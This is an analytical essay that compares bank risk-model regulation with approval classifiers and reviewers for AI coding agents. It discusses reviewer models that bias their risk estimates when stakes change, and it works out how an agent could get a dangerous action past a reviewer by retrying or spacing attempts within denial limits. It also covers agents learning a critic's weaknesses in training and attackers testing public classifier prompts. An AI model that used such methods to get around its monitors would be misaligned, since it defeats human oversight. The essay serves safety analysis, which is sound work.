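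*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through a task. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that watched the work became less confident, and its average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% to 17%. The difference is consistent with models judging work more favorably from inside the conversation, but the studies used different models and tasks. The watching copy's loss of confidence was also of little use for predicting failure, because its confidence fell slightly more when the work was going to succeed than when it was going to fail.

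### The same patch at different stakes

The strongest German evidence comes from comparing two banks' PDs for the same company when only one of the PDs was used to set capital. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) ran a close equivalent with AI code reviewers. They kept the patch the same and changed only how bad a wrong decision would be.

The researchers took 360 problems from public software projects. For each, they chose one AI-written patch that had passed its tests and one that had failed, which gave 720 patches. They gave four reviewing models the problem, the patch, the surrounding code and a warning or all-clear from another model. They asked each reviewing model for the probability that the patch would fail and a decision on whether to accept it.

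In the first version of the prompt, the penalty was 1 for either accepting a failing patch or rejecting a working one, so a reviewer should reject a patch with a failure probability of 50% or more. In the second version, the penalty for accepting a failing patch was 10, which lowered the threshold stated in the prompt to 1 ÷ (10 + 1), or 9.1%. The higher penalty is a reason to reject more patches, but it doesn't affect whether a patch works, so the reviewer's estimate of the failure probability should stay the same.

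It moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Part of that was ordinary variation, since a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. The researchers measured this variation in a smaller sample:

| Reviewer | Average movement, main comparison | Small sample: costs changed | Small sample: same prompt repeated | Net change in average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.8 | 17.4 | 15.4 | −6.8 |
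| Grok-4.3 | 13.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 | +0.1 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 16.9 | 11.4 | 4.6 | −7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 15.3 | 15.4 | 10.5 | −9.6 |

The figures are in percentage points. Only the last column, which comes from a third set of comparisons, takes direction into account. Repeating the prompt moved the estimates 40 to 89% as much as changing the costs did. For DeepSeek, the difference between these two effects could be due to chance, but for the other three it is too large for that.

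Kudum and colleagues conclude that the reviewers' estimates did not shift in a common direction. Grok's estimates moved up about as much as down. Still, the other three reported lower risk on average when a wrong approval cost more, which is when a low estimate does the most damage. The published figures imply that GPT-5.5 estimated the risk below the 9.1% threshold for only two of 200 failing patches when the costs were equal, and for at least 51 when the prompt included the higher cost and the threshold.

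A bank that lowers its PDs when capital is short produces a similar pattern, but the likely causes in AI agents are different. One is anchoring, in which a number in the prompt pulls the answer toward it. After an all-clear, Mistral gave exactly the stated threshold as its probability in 37 of 80 cases, and it never gave that number when the prompt stated a different threshold. GPT-5.5 never copied the threshold, though weaker anchoring might still explain its answers. A reviewer might also first decide to accept a patch and then give a probability that permits it, which would be closer to the behavior of a banker who wants to make a loan. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the cost and the threshold always changed together.

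Either way, the reviewers had nothing to gain. The banks' bias was strongest where a low estimate saved the most capital, but raising the penalty for a wrong approval from 10 to 20 had no consistent effect on the reviewers. If anchoring is the cause, a stated threshold of 80% should raise the reviewers' estimates, whereas a bank gains from a low estimated probability of default wherever the threshold lies.

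### Hiding the stakes from the estimator

The changed probabilities led to bad decisions. The next table gives the average penalty per pair of patches when accepting a failing patch carries a penalty of 10. Rejecting both patches carries a penalty of 1, because one of them works.

| Reviewer | Reviewer's own decisions | Threshold applied by a program, high-cost probabilities | Threshold applied by a program, equal-cost probabilities |
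|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

All four reviewers did worse than a program that rejects every patch. Having a program apply the threshold helped little when the probabilities came from the high-cost prompt. When they came from the equal-cost prompt, the cost fell for every reviewer, but this was because the program rejected nearly every patch. At most 2.25% of patches had a probability below the threshold.

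The researchers then separated the two steps completely. The reviewer estimated the risk without seeing any penalties, and a program adjusted the estimate to past results, combined it with the other model's score and applied the threshold. With equal penalties, this system accepted 58 to 68% of patches at a penalty of 0.69 to 0.85 per pair, on average 0.07 less than with the reviewer's adjusted estimate alone. When the penalty for a wrong approval was 10, it accepted nothing. Separation kept the stakes from distorting the estimate, but the estimate still wasn't accurate enough for the system to approve any patches at the higher penalty.

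IRB also separates the estimate from the decision, because the bank supplies the PD and the Basel Committee's formula turns it into a capital requirement. Banks still underreported, since they know the formula. Unlike a bank supervisor, a developer can keep a model from seeing the costs, at least within one request.

Other studies suggest that the stakes don't always affect a model's estimates. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let ten models answer or skip exam questions and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models' average confidence hardly changed, and they almost never skipped a question, even when the penalty was 10 times the reward and answering was worthwhile only with at least 91% confidence. Averages can hide changes in individual estimates, as they did for Grok. Applying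 the right threshold outside the model improved the results in this study too.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give more reason for optimism. They asked models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including screening patients for kidney disease. Some questions set a threshold, such as 33%, while others expressed the same threshold as a cost or as betting odds. For the most capable models, a single inferred probability per case predicted most of the answers, however the question was worded. Less capable models were less consistent.

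Better models may therefore be less sensitive to the stakes, but greater capability doesn't guarantee this. Of the four models in Kudum and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 gave the most accurate probabilities when it was shown no costs, but made the most expensive decisions when it was shown the high cost.

### How soon an error shows

A bank learns the next day whether a trading loss exceeded its value-at-risk estimate, but it may need decades to learn whether a default probability of 0.05% was right. The delay varies even more for an AI agent's actions. People notice a deleted database within minutes but may never notice a leaked password.

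A person can often recognize a wrong approval of an agent's action before any harm follows. This is harder with a loan, because nobody can read a company's true PD from its file. The record of an agent's session can show, for example, that the user never agreed to a deletion. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes logs that contain the user's request, the agent's actions and each approval decision. When a security tool raises an alert, an AI system examines the logs and passes its analysis to the security team.

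Anthropic used old sessions in a similar way. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, based on how serious the harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference. Errors that the safety systems didn't flag would also be missing from both figures.

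Fast feedback helps only if somebody acts on it. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming jobs in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, and chose the jobs so that a model could do about half of them. The model learned the result of each job it accepted. By the fifth job, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, while GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as many as before and made almost no profit. All the models' decisions made sense given their own estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high and remained so after nine jobs.

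The third premise is therefore weaker for AI agents' actions than for loans to safe companies, as long as the action leaves a trace that somebody looks at.

### How often an agent can try again

Banks get few chances to try a different risk model, whereas a coding agent can rephrase a blocked command in seconds. The 17 large banks in the study of VaR choices disclosed 252 approved model changes between 2002 and 2019, or less than one per bank per year.

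The companies' limits on denials still let an agent retry dangerous actions. Codex stops the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. Suppose the reviewer blocks a dangerous action 90% of the time and its errors are independent. Three attempts in a row give the agent a 27% chance of getting the action through. Any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials, so if the agent makes a harmless request between attempts, it gets ten attempts and a 65% chance. An agent that made one dangerous request in every six would never reach either of Codex's limits. Spacing out attempts doesn't avoid Claude Code's limit of twenty blocks in a session, but twenty attempts would give the agent an 88% chance.

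These figures are upper limits for an agent that keeps trying, and real agents probably fall well below them. A reviewer that rejects a command will often reject a reworded version for the same reason, and it may see the earlier attempts. The agents also have instructions to find a safer approach after a denial, and Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI watches for attempts to game the reviewer.

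An agent could also learn a critic's weaknesses in training, where it gets far more attempts. OpenAI uses automated checks to train Codex to write code, but it trains the reviewer for human users separately. Because the same model writes and reviews the code, OpenAI also watches for signs that it has learned to avoid its own checks. Developers changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on Codex's work and 53% of its comments on people's work. This is weak evidence of a problem, because the gap is small and has other possible explanations, such as Codex and people making different kinds of changes.

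### One critic for many agents

A large bank may have more than a hundred risk models, and its rivals have their own, but a few classifiers serve a very large number of coding agents. In October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. If a flaw caused it to misjudge one pull request in 10,000, it would repeat the same mistake more than ten times a day.

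Attackers also benefit, because the instructions for Auto-review are public and someone who wants to plant a harmful command can test different versions in private first. Companies can make this somewhat harder by replacing part of the instructions with their own.

A shared critic is also easier to repair than the separate models of a hundred banks, which no supervisor could correct as quickly. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of those that auto mode had missed. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the agent's surroundings. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and every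 user could benefit from the same update.

Using several different models may not solve the problem of shared errors, because different models can make the same mistake. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, three models predicted whether a task would succeed before it was attempted. Their predictions agreed in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Which premises hold for which designs

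How soon errors show depends more on the type of harm than on the design of the system. The other three premises vary by design:

| Design | An estimate decides | Somebody gains from a low estimate | The agent can steer toward errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rates its own action in the same conversation | Yes | Yes, the agent | Yes, by choosing both the action and the rating |
| A separate classifier approves actions | Yes, for a minority of actions | Partly, the developer | Somewhat, within the retry limits |
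| A critic judges the agent during training | Yes | Yes, the agent | Yes, over many attempts |
| A reviewer only comments on code | No | Partly, the developer | Little, if a person decides |

The argument from banks applies best to training, where the agent earns more reward for actions with a low risk estimate and gets thousands of chances to find them. It also applies when an agent rates its own actions, although the low ratings seem to come from the format of the conversation, which is easy to change. Hiding the consequences of a high estimate from a separate classifier would keep them from distorting its estimates, but the agent could still retry, and the developer would still want fewer interruptions.

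The argument from banking is only partly convincing for the approval classifiers now in use. The evidence of a one-sided interest in low risk estimates is weaker than in banking, and people can discover mistakes sooner. The more serious concern is that many agents rely on the same classifier and share its weaknesses. That concern would grow if a developer trained agents against the classifier that later approves their actions, because the agents could learn those weaknesses before deployment.

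## Checking risk estimates against outcomes

The 1996 trading rules let a supervisor raise a bank's capital multiplier from three to as much as four if its losses exceed its VaR too often. The supervisor only has to count the days when this happens, without judging how the bank built its model. How well the check works therefore depends on how much the supervisor can learn from a year of trading results, and on how much a high count costs the bank. AI agents produce far more results than a trading desk does, but somebody has to find out which of their actions did harm.

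### Three zones and a rising multiplier

Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank compares each day's 99% VaR with that day's trading result. Every quarter it counts the exceptions, the days when its loss exceeded VaR, over the latest 250 trading days. A correct model produces 2.5 exceptions on average. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the current standard, keeps the same zones for classifying exception counts but applies a lower multiplier to a different risk measure, based on expected shortfall.

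| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier, current standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Yellow (now amber) | 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| | 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| | 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| | 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| | 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The Committee chose the increases to correct the error that the exceptions suggest. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%, so the bank's VaR is in effect a 98% VaR. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a 99% VaR is about 13% higher than a 98% VaR, and raising the multiplier from 3.00 to 3.40 adds about the same percentage.

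Under the 1996 framework, supervisors were expected to apply the increase to a bank in the yellow zone unless it could show that its model was sound. In the red zone the increase was automatic, and a bank could be exempted only in extraordinary circumstances, such as an abrupt change in market behavior. A supervisor can also forbid a bank to use a seriously flawed model.

### What 250 days can reveal

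If exceptions are independent of each other, a correct model has exactly k of them with this probability:

P(k) = (number of ways to choose k days out of 250) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

A correct model, with an exception rate of 1%, has probabilities of 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4% of producing zero, one, two, three and four exceptions. These add up to 89.2%, so it has five or more exceptions 10.8% of the time. If the exception rate is 2%, twice the intended rate, the five probabilities become 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%, so the model stays in the green zone, with four or fewer exceptions, 43.9% of the time.

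Raising the number of exceptions that triggers a penalty would penalize fewer correct models, but also fewer bad ones. According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, if penalties began at seven exceptions, only 1.4% of correct models would be penalized, but 76.4% of models with twice the expected exception rate would not be. More data would reduce both errors. Over 1,000 trading days, with penalties starting at 15 exceptions, each error rate would be about 10% or less. But 1,000 trading days is about four years, and by then the bank may have changed both its model and its portfolio.

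The multiplier also offsets only part of the capital a bank saves by reporting a low VaR. The next table assumes normally distributed, independent results and uses the 1996 multipliers. The last column compares the bank's average requirement with that of a bank whose VaR is correct.

| Actual exception rate | Reported VaR as a share of the correct VaR | Chance of staying in the green zone | Average multiplier | Average capital requirement |
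|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 89.2% | 3.05 | 100% |
| 2% | 88% | 43.9% | 3.32 | 96% |
| 3% | 81% | 12.8% | 3.63 | 96% |
| 5% | 71% | 0.5% | 3.94 | 91% |

A bank that reports 88% of the correct VaR initially needs 12% less capital, but penalties cancel about two thirds of that saving on average. Because the multiplier is capped at four, the saving grows again for larger understatements. A bank that reported half the correct VaR would need about a third less capital than one that reported it accurately. It would also have around 30 exceptions a year, and a supervisor would presumably step in. For large understatements, the threat of losing permission to use the model therefore matters more than the multiplier.

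In practice, exceptions tend to cluster because markets stay turbulent for weeks. A good model can therefore have several exceptions in quick succession, and a bad one can have none in a calm year. The count also doesn't reflect the size of the losses, although the Committee told supervisors to worry more about losses far above the VaR.

The current standard closes some gaps. Banks must leave fees and commissions out of the test, which removes one source of distortion in the profit data. They count exceptions twice, once using actual results and once using the results that unchanged positions would have produced, and the higher count applies. A day with missing data counts as an exception. A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must use the standardized approach.

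Each desk must also pass a test that uses all 250 days instead of only the worst few. The bank compares the daily gains and losses that its risk model produces with those from its full pricing systems. If the correlation between the two is below 0.70, the desk can't use the model. Even in a year without large losses, this test can expose a model that leaves out an important source of risk.

### Why loan estimates are harder to test

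A bank has to wait a year to see whether a one-year PD was right, and defaults among safe borrowers are rare. A bank needs 2,500 borrowers with a PD of 0.1% to expect 2.5 defaults in a year. With that many borrowers, a test that rejected the PD after five or more defaults would be about as weak as the VaR backtest. It would reject 11% of correct PDs and accept 44% of those that were half the true figure.

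Adding borrowers doesn't solve the problem, because defaults cluster in recessions. Under the IRB formula, a very large group of companies with a true PD of 1% and the asset correlation of 0.193 used earlier has a default rate below 0.5% in half of all years and above 3.7% in one year out of 20. A correct PD therefore looks too high in most years and far too low in a few.

Now suppose the bank reports a PD of 1% but the true PD is 2%. In the median year, about 1.2% of the companies default, so the bank's estimate looks nearly right. The error becomes visible only after several years that include a recession, and then the bank can blame the recession. Comparing two banks' PDs for the same company, as in the German study, avoids this problem.

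Under IRB, a bank must adjust PDs that don't match its experience, but both the bank and its supervisor need judgment to decide whether they match. IRB has no table that automatically raises a bank's capital after a certain number of defaults.

### How banks responded to penalties

The Committee hoped that the multiplier would push banks to improve their models. Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, tested this with the 252 model changes from the study of VaR choices and found the opposite. Each additional exception in the past year made a bank about 10 percentage points less likely to change its model in a given quarter, and about 4 points less likely to move to a stricter one.

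A model change was usually associated with about 30% fewer exceptions. But if the bank was already under a penalty, a change was associated with about four times as many. Penalized banks may have made poor changes, or they may have changed their models during a crisis, when exceptions would have continued under any model. The result held when Sizova left out the last quarter of 2008, but the crisis lasted much longer.

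The finding that exceptions discourage model changes is fragile. To separate cause from effect, Sizova predicted each bank's exceptions from stock market volatility and the legal powers of its supervisor. This works only if volatility affects model changes through exceptions alone, but a bank or supervisor might postpone a change because markets are volatile. An earlier draft, *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2021), used data up to 2016 and found that banks were slightly more likely to adopt a stricter model after exceptions.

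Sizova also argues that the penalties are too small to matter. The extra capital required as a penalty averaged at least $11 million a quarter, while changes that loosened a model reduced capital requirements by more than $125 million on average. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the $11 million is an average over all quarters, while the $125 million seems to cover only quarters in which a bank loosened its model. Banks faced a penalty in only about one quarter in ten, so an actual penalty was probably closer to $110 million. Still, a penalty normally ends once the exceptions are more than a year old, while a looser model can lower the requirement for years.

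Under the current standard, ten exceptions still raise the capital requirement by a third, because the starting multiplier and the largest increase were both halved. She bases her claim that the standard halves the penalty on the largest increase alone, which fell from 1.00 to 0.50.

Houben (2018), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk (Digest Summary)*, suggests that regulators vary penalties with the economic cycle, so that banks report accurately when it matters most. Supervisors have instead tended to relax penalties in a crisis. Sizova notes that when the pandemic shook markets in early 2020, the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Swiss regulator agreed to disregard exceptions. They had a reason, since a penalty in a crisis takes up capital just when banks need it. But if banks expect relief, the multiplier deters underreporting least in a crisis, when they gain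 most from a low estimate.

### When a regulator should look away

If outcomes reveal so little, a regulator could demand to see every model a bank has. Leitner and Yilmaz (2017), in *Regulating a Model*, show how this can backfire. In their example, a bank owes 1, holds 1 in cash and some other assets, and can invest the cash in a project that returns either 2 or nothing. Four situations are equally likely:

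| Situation | Chance of success | Other assets | Project's expected profit | Owners' expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.3 | −0.2 | +0.22 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.0 | +0.6 | +0.60 |

In situation 2, the project loses money on average, but the owners still gain because lenders bear most of the loss if it fails. The regulator wants the bank to invest only in situation 4. The bank can build a precise model that identifies the situation, a rough model that detects only situation 1, or both.

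Suppose the regulator sees every model the bank builds. With a precise model, the bank may invest only in situation 4, and its owners gain 0.15 on average. With only a rough model, the regulator can't tell situations 2, 3 and 4 apart, so it allows the project in all three because the project is profitable on average across them. The owners then gain 0.185, so the bank builds only the rough model, and the project's average profit is 0.05.

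If the regulator promises to look only at the rough model, the bank builds both and uses the precise one privately to avoid situation 3. The average profit rises to 0.10, so the regulator does better by not looking at the precise model. This changes if the bank owes only 0.8. Its owners then gain less from a failed project, and the precise model is worth building even if the regulator sees it, so the regulator should look at both.

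In the general version, full scrutiny is best when the bank gains either a lot or very little from knowing more, and partial scrutiny can be best in between. This assumes that a bank can choose how much to find out but can't bias the findings. The result is a good argument against punishing banks for what their private models reveal, but a weak one against checking for optimistic models. Penalizing an AI model for what it writes in its reasoning can similarly destroy the information that a monitor relies on.

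### JPMorgan's exceptions in 2025

JPMorgan had six exceptions from October 2024 to June 2025, two in each quarter. According to *JP Morgan's VAR limits blown twice during haywire Q1*, the first four losses ranged from 108% to 262% of VaR. JPMorgan Chase's capital report for June 2025 gives a multiplier of 3.5, the value the 1996 table prescribes for six exceptions.

The higher multiplier added $4.1 billion to JPMorgan's risk-weighted assets, as *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan's market RWAs* reports. At 8%, that meant about $330 million more in required capital, and the bank had $303 billion of Tier 1 capital. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* overstated the increase as billions of dollars and described it as a crackdown by the Federal Reserve. People familiar with the bank told the outlet that the increase was automatic, and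 the table supports them.

Bankers blamed the exceptions on the turbulence that followed the US tariffs of 2 April 2025. JPMorgan declined to comment to Global Trading, but it explains in its capital report that exceptions can be more frequent than expected when volatility differs from that of the previous 12 months, the period its model takes its data from. It adds that revenue outside the test, such as fees and trading within the day, may more than offset a loss. Both points are fair, but four of the six exceptions came before 2 April, and the last two alone would not have led to a penalty.

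JPMorgan's exception count doesn't show whether its VaR was too low or its traders were unlucky. A correct model has six or more exceptions in only 4.1% of years, but there are six big US trading banks. If all six had correct models and independent results, at least one would reach six exceptions in about 22% of years.

The end of the penalty is harder to explain. JPMorgan Chase reported two more exceptions in the last quarter of 2025, bringing the year's total to at least six, but its multiplier was back at 3.0 on 31 December. The preceding 250 business days cover almost the whole year, so the table would normally give at least 3.5. The bank attributes the 3.0 to the number of exceptions, but doesn't say which ones counted or whether supervisors disregarded any, as they can. Barclays stayed in the amber zone with five exceptions in 2025, according to a headline listed in *JP Morgan logs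 two VAR breaches as trading revenue slumps*.

### How many harmless actions are enough

A developer might want to show that an AI agent causes serious harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 actions. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no serious harm in n actions would be 0.9999^n. This falls to 5% at n = 29,956, so about 30,000 actions without serious harm support the claim with 95% confidence. If one action causes serious harm, the developer needs about 47,000 actions in total for the same confidence, and if two do, about 63,000.

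A busy service can collect that many actions very quickly, while a bank gets 250 trading days a year however large it is. But the calculation assumes independent actions, and actions within a session are related. An agent that misunderstands a request may make the same mistake throughout. A standard approximation multiplies the required number by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of actions per session and r is the correlation between them. For sessions of 50 actions:

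| Correlation within a session | Actions needed | Sessions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 44,700 | 894 |
| 0.1 | 177,000 | 3,540 |
| 1 | 1,500,000 | 30,000 |

Correlation between sessions is a bigger problem. If every session relies on the same model, and that model always mishandles a rare kind of backup system, then a million actions on other systems provide no evidence of that error. Updating the agent or its classifier also weakens the old evidence, since the update may introduce new mistakes.

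The developer also has to notice the harm. If people discover only half of the harmful actions, 30,000 apparently harmless actions support an upper limit of 2 harmful actions in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. Banks don't have this problem with trading losses, because their accounts record every loss whether or not anyone suspects the model.

### Anthropic's review of flagged sessions

A grading model reviewed Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. It identified serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The severity scale ran from 0, for overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for leaking a company's entire source code. Harm graded 7 or higher, such as deleting rows from a live database, counted as serious. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed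 to let Anthropic use their data.

Anthropic found a gap in the same direction at every severity level it tested. This finding is the closest thing to a backtest of an approval classifier in use, because it is based on what agents did in real work rather than on the classifier's scores on prepared cases.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in all sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so auto mode could have the lower percentage but more harmful sessions. For example, if each mode had 100,000 sessions and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 auto mode ones, there would be 63 harmful manual sessions (6.3% of 1,000) and 72 harmful auto mode sessions (2.4% of 3,000).

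A developer could estimate the harm in unflagged sessions by grading a random sample of them, but the sample would have to be large. Suppose 1% of auto mode sessions are flagged, so that known harm affects 0.024% of all sessions. If the developer checked 3,000 unflagged sessions and found no harm, the true rate of harm across all unflagged sessions could still be as high as 0.1%, about four times the known rate.

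Grading by a model adds errors, and random errors would make the two modes look more alike than they are. If 6% of sessions in one mode and 2% in the other were harmful, and the grader missed a fifth of the harmful sessions and wrongly marked 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, the measured rates would be 5.7% and 2.6%.

Errors shared by the classifier and the grader could have the opposite effect. Auto mode's classifier most often fails by treating a vague request as permission, and the grader also has to judge how explicitly the user asked. If the grader makes the same mistakes, it will excuse many of the harmful actions that the classifier let through. Manual sessions wouldn't benefit in the same way, because no classifier selected their actions. For this to explain the whole gap, the grader would have to excuse about 60% of the harmful auto mode sessions, which seems high. People could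 test for this by grading a sample of the same sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

### Whether an agent loses permissions after an error

After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns to manual approval and Codex ends the agent's turn. These limits count only the actions that the classifier blocked, so a dangerous action that it approved is not counted, even if someone discovers the damage the next day. A similar bank rule would count the trades that a VaR limit had prevented but not the losses that exceeded VaR.

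Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published rules for these products automatically reduce an agent's permissions after a harmful approval. The companies do respond to errors in other ways, as when Anthropic strengthened its classifier after outside testers found attacks it missed, and customers can turn auto mode off. Someone has to decide on each of these responses, whereas the multiplier rises by a fixed amount that the bank knows in advance.

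Returning to manual approval may not reduce the risk. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and the paid testers in Anthropic's study rejected far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. A stricter threshold, or a smaller set of actions the agent may take at all, would be closer to a higher capital requirement.

A rule for AI agents modeled on the backtest would have the same statistical limits. With a target of 1 harmful action in 10,000, a developer could check a random sample of 25,000 actions and tighten the agent's permissions if five or more had caused harm. An agent that exactly met the target would have its permissions tightened about 11% of the time, and one with twice the allowed rate would keep its permissions about 44% of the time. The actions might take only minutes to collect, but someone would have to examine all 25,000 for harm.

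## Floors, fixed rules and outside examination

A backtest can raise a bank's capital requirement only after losses have shown that its risk model was wrong, which may take many years for loans to safe companies. Regulators have therefore added checks that don't depend on losses. They limit how low an estimate may go, compare different banks' estimates for the same borrowers, and send examiners to inspect the models. Developers of AI agents have adopted versions of some of these checks, mostly by choice.

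### The output floor

In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed to its main limits on banks' risk estimates. Its *Finalising Basel III* (2017) gives two reasons for them. Banks have an incentive to minimize risk weights when their own models set their capital, and some assets default too rarely for any model to be reliable. The output floor limits how much a bank can lower its total capital requirement by using its own models. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, first with its own models and then with standardized approaches only. Its capital requirement is based on the first result or 72.5% of the second, whichever is higher.

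The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* illustrates the rule with an invented bank:

| Risk-weighted assets | Bank's own approaches | Standardized approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, class A | 45 | 80 |
| Loans, class B | 5 | 32 |
| Loans, class C (no model) | 12 | 12 |
| Trading | 2 | 4 |
| Operational risk (no model) | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 76 | 140 |

The floor is 72.5% of 140, or 101.5. That is more than 76, so the bank must use 101.5. At 8%, its minimum capital rises by a third, from 6.08 to 8.12. Without models, the bank would need 11.20.

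This bank gains nothing by lowering its estimates further. If it cut class B from 5 to 1, its own total would fall to 72, but its requirement would stay the same. The floor therefore removes the incentive to underreport for any bank whose own total is already below it.

The floor also brings back a problem from Basel I, which gave banks a reason to look for the riskiest borrowers in each class. The bank could replace some of its loans with riskier ones that have the same standardized weight. Its own measure of risk could rise by a third, from 76 to 101.5, before it needed more capital.

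Because the floor applies to the total, a very low estimate for one portfolio can also go unnoticed among more cautious estimates elsewhere. In the example, the bank's model for class B gives less than a sixth of the standardized figure. A bank with enough other, unmodeled assets could use the same model without breaching the floor.

The German loans from 2008 to 2012 give a rough idea of how much underestimation a floor would correct. The banks' PDs implied average capital of about 4.5 per 100 lent, while the actual default rates implied about 8.0. If every loan had a standardized weight of 100%, a floor of 72.5% would have required 5.8. That would have closed a little over a third of the gap, or less if some companies had good credit ratings, which lower the standardized weight.

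### Minimum inputs

The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* also sets minimums for the numbers a bank enters into the IRB formula. The PD for a company or bank must be at least 0.05%. A bank that estimates its own loss given default (LGD) must use at least 25% for an unsecured corporate loan. Neither minimum applies to lending to governments.

The capital charge is proportional to LGD, so the LGD minimum can raise it substantially. For the earlier loan, with a PD of 1% and a maturity of 2.5 years, an LGD of 45% gave a charge of 7.39 per 100 lent. An LGD of 10% would give 1.64, and the minimum of 25% raises that to 4.11.

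The minimum PD has much less effect. In the safest quarter of the German IRB loans, where most of the capital was missing, the banks' average PD estimate was 0.06%, already above the new minimum. With both inputs at their minimums, a bank needs only about 0.87 of capital for every 100 it lends unsecured for 2.5 years, compared with 8 under Basel I.

A higher minimum PD would have caught more of the German underestimation, but it would also have treated many companies alike. With a minimum of 0.5%, a bank would need the same capital for a company with a true PD of 0.05% as for one ten times as likely to default.

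### Risks that banks may no longer model

The Committee no longer lets banks use their own models at all for shares or for operational risk, which covers losses from failed processes, staff misconduct and outside events. Large fines after the financial crisis had shown how poorly models predicted operational losses.

For loans to other banks and to companies in groups with revenue above €500 million, a bank may still estimate the PD but must take the other inputs from the regulator. The Basel Committee sets the LGD for an unsecured senior loan at 45% for financial institutions and 40% for other companies.

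Banks still estimate the PD after this change, and the German evidence casts doubt on those estimates. The change does remove a real source of disagreement, since in the US survey of shared loans the highest LGDs would have required twice as much capital as the lowest.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The Committee's standards take effect only when national authorities adopt them, and the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have done so differently.

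The largest US banks currently calculate two sets of capital ratios, one with standardized weights and one with their own models, and must meet the minimum under both. Their models for loans can therefore raise their capital requirement but can't lower it below the standardized result. In March 2026 US regulators proposed ending the use of these models for loans and operational risk. The Federal Reserve staff memo *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models have added complexity and burden without enough benefit. It supports removing them for the sake of simplicity and consistency between banks, and doesn't accuse banks of underreporting.

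The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would still let banks use their own models for trading, but would replace VaR with a measure based on expected shortfall and add a standardized method as a fallback. The 72.5% floor would not apply to these models, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*, whereas the EU and UK floors also cover trading. In the Basel Committee's example, the trading model reduces risk-weighted assets from 4 to 2, and the US proposal could allow a reduction of that size.

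The proposal is not yet final. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a final vote that month, as Schroeder reports in *Bowman* (2026). The Board scheduled the vote for 10 December, according to Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026).

Removing the models would make the rules only slightly stricter. Aiken and colleagues estimate that the new calculation would raise the largest banks' requirements for common equity, the best form of capital, by 1.4%. Requirements for trading would rise, but lower requirements for ordinary lending would offset most of that rise. A separate change to the surcharge for the most important banks would cut requirements by 3.8%. Combined with planned changes to stress tests, the two measures would cut requirements by 4.8%.

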